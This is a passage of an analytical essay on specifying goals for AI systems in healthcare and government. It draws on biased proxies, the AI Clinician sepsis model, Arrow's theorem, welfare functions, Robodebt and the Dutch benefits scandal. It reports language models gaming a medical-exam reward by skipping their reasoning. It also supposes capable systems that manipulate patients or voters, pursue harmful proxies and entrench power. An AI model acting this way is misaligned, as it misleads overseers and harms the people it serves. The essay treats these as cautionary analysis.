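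A system built like current language models is unlikely to follow the plan Russell describes, because these models have learned from human writing what people mean by curing cancer, and most would refuse to give anyone a tumour. This is little reassurance about systems that learn treatment from a numerical reward, because the reward is their only information about the goal.

### Spending as a proxy for need

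Patients have already lost out because of a badly chosen measure. The care-management algorithm that ranked people by their healthcare spending was one of a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had data that outsiders seldom get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and what later happened to the people it scored.

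Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a programme that offered extra attention from nurses and more appointments. It automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

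The algorithm did not use race as an input. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs, so it worked well as a predictor of cost, its proxy for health needs. But among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These gaps arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly due to poorer access to care. A more capable model with the same target would not have helped, because predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the gaps.

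To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

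| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all costs in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group and modestly reduced the ability to find expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

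The new target is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before it can enter the record, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. Need is also easier to measure than benefit, as in the intensive care example. The programme's users assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from it, but extra appointments may not help someone whose disease is very advanced.

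### The AI Clinician

The spending algorithm only ranked people, whereas reinforcement learning trains a system to choose a sequence of treatments. According to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a 2018 guide, the designer must define the states a patient can be in, the available actions, and the reward *r*<sub>*t*</sub> at each step. The system then looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The designer must therefore express everything they want from treatment in *r*<sub>*t*</sub> or in the limits on the actions.

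Researchers have often tried this on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to use. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system called the AI Clinician on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In training, it received 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

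That reward is hard to cheat, since a patient is either alive or not. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 survey, rates such two-valued rewards as less prone to misspecification than rewards built from an organ-failure score. However, the system gets only one piece of feedback per patient, which slows learning and makes estimates of how well a policy works noisier. The reward also leaves out most of what the woman with lung cancer cared about. The system receives the full 100 points even if a patient survives with permanent kidney failure or dies on day 91.

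In a 2019 paper, Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the system for giving too little weight to short-term goals, such as keeping blood pressure from falling too low. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed to trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had reduced survival. Their argument seems stronger, because survival matters to patients in itself, whereas blood pressure is a proxy for it, and doctors do not agree on the right blood-pressure target. *Artificial intelligence in health care* also notes that a single target for all septic patients increasingly looks inappropriate.

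The evaluation is a more serious problem. Trying an untested policy on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers estimated its value from records of how doctors had treated patients. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each recorded patient *i* a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. This is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the treatments the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would have chosen them. If *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the patient's reward, the estimated value of the policy is Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*R*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Patients who received what the policy would have recommended count heavily, and the rest count for little or nothing. On 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, the doctors' treatment scored 56.9 on the scale from −100 to 100, and the AI Clinician's policy scored 84.5.

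An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Of 100 patients, 40 are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 38 of them survive. The other 60 are severely ill and receive drugs, and 42 of them survive. The doctors' policy saves 80 of the 100 patients and scores 60. A policy of never giving drugs is judged only on the 40 mild cases, because only their treatment matches it. Since 95% of them survived, this policy scores 90, and withholding drugs from everyone appears much better than what the doctors did.

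Jeter and colleagues found something like this when a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method had in effect evaluated that policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These objections to the comparison are reasonable, but they do not restore much confidence in the method, because an estimate that can rank no treatment above ordinary care may also misjudge a policy whose faults are less obvious.

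The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations. This may mean that the recommendations were good, or that doctors' doses matched them in the easy cases. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture. Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system could treat people. In their reply, they called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and both papers asked for tests on current patients.

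Researchers still have not agreed on what reward a treatment system should optimise. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) found "significant ambiguity" on this question. A benchmark from June 2026, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*, returned to an organ-failure score, arguing that it suits a sequence of decisions better than a single final outcome does. Other work has studied how doctors use such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* drew on the AI Clinician's dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios in an experiment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) defines the optimal treatment as the one that experts rated highest. Expert ratings are a sensible choice when, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) puts it,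 the influence of treatment on an individual's outcome is "largely unknowable". But a system that learned to satisfy those ratings would inherit the experts' mistakes, and nobody could use the ratings to show that it had surpassed the experts.

### Several measures and hard limits

A designer can reduce the damage from any one proxy by using several. The manufacturer's combined index of health and cost is a simple case. Tarek and Beheshti tried a more elaborate version on language models that answer medical exam questions, which they describe in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025). Models that earned points only for correct answers had learned to skip the reasoning, or to put it outside the section reserved for it. The new reward was

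*R* = *w*<sub>b</sub>*R*<sub>b</sub> − *w*<sub>a</sub>*P*<sub>a</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>*P*<sub>s</sub>

where *R*<sub>b</sub> rewards a correct answer, *P*<sub>a</sub> penalises giving the answer away without reasoning, *P*<sub>s</sub> penalises the wrong structure, and the *w* terms set how much each counts. The models hacked the reward less and kept good accuracy.

Tarek and Beheshti wrote both penalties after seeing the failures, as people usually do, so a new trick would go unpunished until someone noticed it. The penalties are themselves proxies. The program detects a premature answer by comparing the model's reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the answer is definitely", so a more capable model might learn to give the answer away in other words.

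A larger gain can also outweigh a penalty. If the cancer-curing system lost 1,000 points for each person it experimented on without consent and gained 2,000 for each life it saved sooner, it might well go ahead with the experiments. A hard limit rules them out whatever the gain, because the designer asks for the highest score only among plans that respect the limit.

Hard limits need careful wording. "Never treat without consent" would leave an unconscious accident victim to die, and a capable system could stretch any exception added to prevent this. Hard limits can also rule out better treatments. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI Clinician to doses that doctors had used fairly often, and in 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. This restriction excludes reckless doses, but it would also exclude better treatments that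 doctors had not thought of, which are much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence.

### Learning what patients and clinicians want

Instead of writing the goal down, a designer can have the system infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what doctors did and works back to a reward that would explain their choices. It assumes that they chose well. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains how learning from comparisons relaxes that assumption: someone judges which of two courses of treatment went better, and neither has to be ideal. The study's own approach is to learn the goal of sepsis treatment from clinical narratives. A common formula for such comparisons gives the probability that a judge prefers course *A* to course *B* as

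*P*(*A* over *B*) = *e*<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*R*(*B*)</sup>)

and the system adjusts its estimate of the reward *R* until the formula fits the judgements.

A system that infers the goals of treatment from medical records can learn things that nobody thought to state explicitly, such as how much discomfort doctors consider acceptable for a small chance of recovery. But clinical notes contain the clinician's view of how things went, and the patient may have seen it differently. Past choices also reflect past injustice. If Black patients received less care than other patients with the same illness, the system could infer that doctors considered less care appropriate for them.

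Asking patients directly is better, but people change their minds as an illness progresses, and their answers depend on how someone frames the question. An average of many patients' preferences would misrepresent the woman who wanted to attend the wedding. A very persuasive system could also raise its score by talking patients into wanting what it already planned to do.

A general-purpose model uses its own priorities to decide whatever its instructions leave open, and asking the model is a poor way to find out what those priorities are. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on 3,000 written dilemmas in which values such as truthfulness, privacy and care conflicted. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also compared the ranking of values implied by each model's choices with the ranking the model gave when asked. The correlations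 were −0.12 and −0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both models placed privacy 14th of 16 when asked but first in their choices. Priorities also differed between models from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. Newer models have replaced all of these, and choices in written dilemmas may not predict treatment decisions. Still, a hospital that replaced one model with another could change the goal of treatment without knowing it, even if it kept the same instructions.

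### Deferring when values are uncertain

Russell proposes building systems that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them, an approach Ueda and colleagues recommend for medicine. When a patient's values are unclear, the system should defer to the patient or the clinician. In one formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the machine both work toward the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is.

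An invented example shows why such a system would ask. Let *p* be the system's estimate of the probability that a patient wants an operation. The operation is worth 10 if she wants it and −20 if she does not, and asking her subtracts 1 for the time and distress involved. Operating without asking is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average. Asking first is worth 10*p* − 1 on average, because the system then operates only if she agrees. At *p* = 0.7, operating without asking is worth 1 and asking first is worth 6. The system asks because it is uncertain what she wants, so nobody has to program it with a duty to ask.

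Under the same formula, the system stops asking once *p* exceeds 0.95, because the expected benefit is then too small to justify asking, and it operates without consulting the patient. This would be efficient if the estimate were right, but a system could be just as confident and wrong if it had learned from biased records or if its list of possible goals omitted the patient's real one. Many people in intensive care also cannot answer questions. A health service can require the system to consult the patient or family before certain treatments however confident it is, as doctors already must for most operations. The service would have to allow exceptions in emergencies and decide in advance what the system may do while it waits for an answer.

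## Specifying the goals of public policy

A doctor can usually settle most of the question of what a treatment should achieve by asking the patient. A government cannot settle the goals of a policy by asking one person, because its rules bind everyone, including people who think those rules serve the wrong purpose. Better data would not resolve a disagreement about purpose, so someone has to decide how to combine conflicting goals.

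### Majorities that contradict themselves

The obvious instruction for a system is "do what the people want". Suppose a town can fund only one of three projects, and its three voters rank them as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | School | Tax cut |
| Ben | School | Tax cut | Clinic |
| Chloe | Tax cut | Clinic | School |

Two of the three voters, Ana and Chloe, prefer the clinic to the school, and Ana and Ben prefer the school to the tax cut. If the town's preferences were consistent, it would also prefer the clinic to the tax cut, but Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the clinic. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the system picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

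The order of voting then decides the result. If the town votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. A system that controlled only the order of voting could therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's preferences.

The same thing can happen in larger groups. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

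| 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Three ordinary ways of counting these votes produce three different winners. B wins if only first choices count. If the count eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its six votes to those voters' second choices, A beats B by 12 to 11. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

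### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists the four conditions that he wanted such a rule to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
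- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers the clinic to the school depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of the tax cut.

No rule can meet all four and always produce a complete ranking without circles. Under a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, if a rule picks one winner from three or more possible winners and no voter is a dictator, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting a preference. In the example with 23 voters, counting first choices elects B, the option that four of C's supporters like least. If those four pretend to prefer A, A wins. Citizens would have the same reason to lie to a system that asked them what they wanted.

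Telling an AI system to "do what the people want" is an incomplete specification, because someone still has to choose the rule for combining preferences, and that choice can decide the policy. Greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty, because Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns what is logically possible. If the designers don't choose a rule, their training method will probably determine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the usual way of training language models on human ratings compresses everyone's preferences into a single score. If 60% of the raters prefer lower taxes and 40% prefer better services, the model may learn that lower taxes are the right answer.

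Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible pattern of disagreement, and many real disagreements have a simpler pattern. For example, if voters differ only over how much to spend, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their own favourite, majority preferences don't form a cycle and the middle voter's favourite beats every other. So the theorem does not show that democratic decisions are meaningless, or that a system could never respond sensibly to public opinion. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) mentions a proof, based on Arrow's theorem, that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. A result of that kind applies only where Arrow's conditions hold.

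Arrow's rules also use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly anyone feels. Ben may mildly prefer the tax cut to the clinic, while Ana urgently needs the clinic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that partial comparisons of welfare between people might offer a way around the theorem. A designer would then need a way to compare Ana's need with Ben's. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that social choice theory seems unable to settle this question of measurement or the question of standing, meaning whose preferences count. "The people" could include children, prisoners, foreigners who live downstream of a new dam, and generations not yet born.

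### Total, average or worst off

A welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into one number for the system to maximise. In an imaginary country with three inhabitants, the government can choose between three policies. One promotes growth, one pays for a safety net, and one encourages larger families, so that a fourth person is born. The table gives each person's wellbeing on a scale where 10 is an excellent life and 0 is a life not worth living.

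| Policy | Wellbeing of each person | Total | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 9, 9, 3 | 21 | **7** | 3 |
| Safety net | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 5.7 | **5** |
| Larger families | 7, 7, 4, 4 | **22** | 5.5 | 4 |

Three systems could agree on every fact about what each policy would do and still choose different policies. A system that maximises total wellbeing would choose the policy that leads to larger families, one that maximises average wellbeing would choose the policy that leads to economic growth, and one that considers only the wellbeing of the worst-off person would choose the safety net.

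Many people want to give the worst off extra weight without ignoring everybody else. Economists often write this as

*W* = Σ *u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1−ρ</sup> / (1 − ρ)

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is person *i*'s wellbeing and ρ (any value except 1, which needs a separate formula) sets how much priority the badly off receive. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the plain total, and growth beats the safety net by 21 to 17. At ρ = 2 the safety net wins, by −0.53 to −0.56. The choice switches at a ρ of about 1.7. A minister who would never let a programmer decide between growth and a safety net might not notice the programmer setting ρ.

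Each simple function also leads to something terrible if a system pursues it far enough. Maximising the total leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) discusses in a review of impossibility results. This is the conclusion that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. A million people at 9 add up to 9 million, but 100 million people at 0.1 add up to 10 million. The average, by contrast, would rise from 7 to 9 if the unhappy third person in the growth policy died. These are thought experiments, and no finance ministry could carry either plan very far, but a superintelligence might be able to. A function that works well enough for comparing two budgets is therefore not necessarily safe to maximise.

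### Robodebt

Governments have rarely given a computer program a goal as ambitious as a welfare function. The two best-known failures came from much simpler instructions about recovering money.

In 2015 the Australian government approved a plan to recover overpaid benefits, expecting it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The program, which became known as Robodebt, compared the earnings that recipients had declared with the yearly earnings that their employers had reported to the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department asked recipients to explain any difference online. If a recipient did not answer, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread the earnings evenly over the fortnights of the period and recalculated the benefit. But the law based each payment on what the person had actually earned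 in that fortnight.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the program, using that average, calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It bills her for $5,525 plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

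Officials had seldom averaged incomes before, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Staff used to review about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as part of a plan to examine 866,857 cases. In its own pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, and anyone who failed to reply could receive a debt based on averaging. The department left the responsible division's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

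The overview in Tasmanian Times also shows how many people could have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that income would be assessed the same way as before. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped only in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case that, according to its own legal advice, it had little hope of winning. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said that at least three suicides appeared to have resulted from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

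Estimates of how many people the Robodebt scheme affected range from about 433,000 (*Accountability and justice*) to more than 500,000 (the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts refunds and cancelled debts together at $1.76 billion. Victims received another $112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in June 2026. They are still waiting for most of the $475 million, with the fixed payments due between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Together with the refunds and cancelled debts, these payments come to about $2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme was supposed to save.

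### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor, so parents with two passports could face an investigation when others with identical paperwork did not. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and justice"), found that officials shared unlawfully processed data and risk scores that they could not substantiate.

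The authority recovered benefits on an all-or-nothing basis, so a wrong score could do more damage than it would have under a proportionate penalty. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the fees. The authority would demand the whole €10,000, while a proportionate rule would require her to repay only a small sum. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved this approach for years although it knew of the "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

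DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some of these children might have been removed even if their parents had kept the benefit.

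The scheme to compensate honest parents who had been treated as fraudsters may itself have been wrongly specified, so that it also paid parents who were unaffected. The government counted parents as victims if the authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter, and it believed parents who said that no letter had come. It has paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported on a newspaper investigation whose sources claimed that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, and that politicians had blocked the use of records showing that many letters had been sent. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

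### What a more capable system would have changed

Both programs are useful here as evidence about how governments specify goals, although neither was anywhere near superintelligent and Robodebt, as the lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, was not technically an AI system. For this purpose, it helps to consider the faults in the program, the law and the conduct of officials separately.

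| Source of the fault | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Treated average income as actual income | Treated dual nationality as a sign of risk |
| Law | Sound on this point, but the program broke it | Badly designed, and courts accepted full recovery for small errors |
| Officials | Hid doubts about legality and ignored tribunal decisions | Treated mistakes as fraud and disregarded safeguards |

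A more capable system could have fixed many of the programs' faults. It could have matched payslips or bank records to each fortnight and found better signs of fraud than a second passport. It would also have detected within seconds that averaging conflicted with Australian law.

Government lawyers had noticed that too, but it made no difference. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one misled another department's staff while they prepared the submission to Cabinet, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution. Officials who were willing to hide a lawyer's warning could also have hidden a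 warning from an AI system.

In the Dutch case, a better program could have made things worse. Suppose 1,000 parents have made small mistakes. If a weak model finds 300 of them and a strong one finds 900, the strong model ruins three times as many families under an all-or-nothing rule. The inquiry also found that agencies had to cover costs with the money they recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud "even where none existed". A superintelligence with the goal of maximising recovered money would have the same incentive and act on it much more effectively. It might discover, for example, that accusing people who never open their letters recovers the most money.

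### Whether good results are enough

Both scandals happened under elected governments, which gives people who favour delegation a good argument. The Dutch inquiry concluded that members of parliament passed poor laws, failed to correct them and, along with journalists, pushed for a harder line on fraud. A machine does not have to win elections. It can apply the same rule to everybody and has no use for bribes, which is why the Albanian government promoted Diella as a cure for corruption. Defenders would say that if such a machine also produced better schools and fewer deaths, citizens would have little to complain about.

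Some evidence suggests that people like what such systems propose. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* cites an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which participants played an investment game and an AI model, trained on human preferences, proposed how to redistribute the wealth. Most participants supported its proposal. But voting for one scheme in a game doesn't show that people would agree to live under whatever the system decides next.

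Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for letting citizens take part in political decisions: citizens provide information, they make sure that different interests count, and taking part may be valuable in itself. The first two reasons might be weaker if a superintelligence could gather the information and infer people's preferences on its own. The third might still hold, or people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to insist on taking part when this only made the results worse.

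Critics of delegation answer that people are owed reasons, a vote and a way to remove those who govern them, however good the decisions are. People under a kind ruler whom nobody can remove still depend on that ruler staying kind. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the program had calculated a debt, which would have wronged even someone who owed the money. The power to remove a government also matters in practice. Australia's Labor party promised a royal commission into Robodebt and set one up after it won power in 2022. The Dutch example is less encouraging, since Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal there in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later and he stayed on as prime minister.

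Supporters of delegation can best reply that it can include all of these protections. A parliament could appoint a system for a fixed term, keep the power to switch it off and require it to explain every decision, perhaps more clearly than a minister would. Citizens already accept unelected judges and central bankers on roughly these terms. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar rules for automated government decisions: a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, publication of the business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to audit the results.

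These rules would suit a program like Robodebt, whose central mistake can be stated in one sentence, but they would be less useful for a superintelligence whose reasoning no expert can follow. Its explanations would also be hard to rely on. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a system had this ability, a vote to keep it in office would prove very little. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if that person had their own qualified AI adviser. This would help if people had good reason to trust the adviser.

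The critics' strongest point is that "better results" assumes an agreed standard. In the three-person country, growth gives better results by one welfare function and worse results by another. A superintelligence could describe each policy's effects more accurately than any ministry, but that would not settle which function to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that an AI planner impartially devoted to everyone's preferences would go against the incentives of every developer who could realistically build one, so a government might never be offered a neutral system. The argument for delegation is therefore most convincing where citizens already agree on what counts as a good result and outsiders can check whether it was achieved, as when a system looks for signs that bidders have rigged a tender. It is weakest for decisions such as a national benefit rule, where people disagree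 mostly about the goal.

### Leaving only the means to the system

One compromise is for elected bodies to set the goals and the system to work out how to reach them. Central banks offer a precedent. In Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2% and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. This works fairly well because the target is a single number that anyone can look up and the bank has few tools. Even so, the choice of means affects who gains, because a higher rate helps savers and hurts people with mortgages.

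The more tools a system has, the harder it becomes to separate the choice of goals from the choice of means. Suppose a parliament instructs a system to halve child poverty within ten years on a fixed budget. One plan gives cash to poor families and lifts 400,000 children out of poverty. Another lifts 450,000 but requires parents to let the state monitor their spending. A third offers poor adults money not to have children, which reduces the number of poor children without making any child better off. Parliament never stated how to weigh privacy against reducing poverty, or whether it wanted to reduce the number of poor children or improve children's lives, so if the system picks a plan, it decides these questions for parliament.

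Robodebt shows the same problem in a real government. Few people would object to its goal of recovering overpayments. But averaging income, which looked like an administrative means to that goal, moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient. It also replaced the entitlement in the law, which depended on each fortnight's income, with a different one. Changing the law openly would have required a retrospective amendment, which the Royal Commission thought would have met opposition in parliament and among the public.

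Parliament can add limits, such as a ban on monitoring household spending. Each limit is another statement of what the country values, so writing good limits means specifying more of the goal. Nobody can foresee every plan that a superintelligence might find, so a list of banned methods will have gaps. A list of permitted methods is safer but, like the AI Clinician's restriction to familiar doses, also rules out inventive plans.

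In a better version of the compromise, the system proposes several plans, estimates who gains and loses under each, and leaves the choice to parliament. The system would still have power over the agenda, like whoever sets the order of votes in the town with three voters. If it can generate thousands of plans and shows only three, it has already made most of the decision. Opposition parties and the people affected should therefore be able to have their own plans worked out in the same detail, preferably by a system from another developer.

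Parliament also has limited time. If a system makes 10,000 choices a year about how to pursue its goal, and 1% of them involve a real conflict of values, parliament has to debate 100, which is demanding but possible. Finding those 100 also requires judgment, so it should be done by people who answer to parliament and can pull out any choice for review. An expiry date on the goal would also help, because it would force a new vote and make it harder for the system, or the people who control it, to entrench their power.

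## Checking what a more capable system would do with the specification

A health service or ministry that has written a goal will usually try it first on the system it already has. Good results from that trial are weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave, since the weaker one may have behaved well only because it could not find a harmful plan that scored higher. For example, a simple scheduling program told to shorten a waiting list can do little except fill cancelled appointments, but a more capable system might work out that removing patients from the list is quicker.

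### How a gain turns into a loss

Suppose a hospital ward has 100 nursing hours a day and spends 20 on treatment and 80 on comfort. The value of each activity is the square root of its hours, so every extra hour adds less than the one before. A system can reassign the hours, but its proxy measures only treatment.

| Hours moved from comfort to treatment | Proxy (treatment only) | Real worth (treatment plus comfort) |
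|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 80 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Given the same incomplete proxy, a system that can move only 30 hours improves the ward, while one that can move all 80 gets the best possible score and leaves the ward worse off than before. The managers would naturally conclude from the first result that they had specified the goal well.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to raise them all indefinitely. The system keeps changing the world to maximize a proxy that includes only some of these features. If this process settles, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could give up a little of an omitted feature,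 use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

An omitted feature's lowest possible value need not be a disaster. Comfort on the ward, for example, can fall only to zero hours. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must end in a state that is either impossible or very bad, which tends to be true when returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very far, as public trust or freedom from pain perhaps can. If both conditions hold, fully optimising the proxy eventually leads to an outcome at least as bad as any that could be named.

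These theorems assume that the system reaches the best attainable score and that nobody changes the proxy or steps in. A hospital would probably notice the neglect on the ward before comfort reached zero. The theorems also don't show how soon gain turns to loss, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that discuss limiting optimisation for similar reasons. But someone who cannot locate the turning point cannot tell whether a given limit lies below it. Moving in small steps and measuring the real outcome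 after each one is easier to put into practice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies. The first forbids the system to change anything the proxy does not mention, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But this requires a list of everything people value, and the lack of such a list caused the problem. The second updates the proxy regularly to cover whatever matters most at the moment. On the ward, the managers would add comfort to the proxy once treatment had 50 hours. Updating guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. If the system can waste resources, the best guaranteed result in the model comes from switching it off at once. A superintelligence that could reorganise a hospital overnight would fail the speed condition unless somebody slowed it down. Updating also requires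 that people remain able to change the system's goal.

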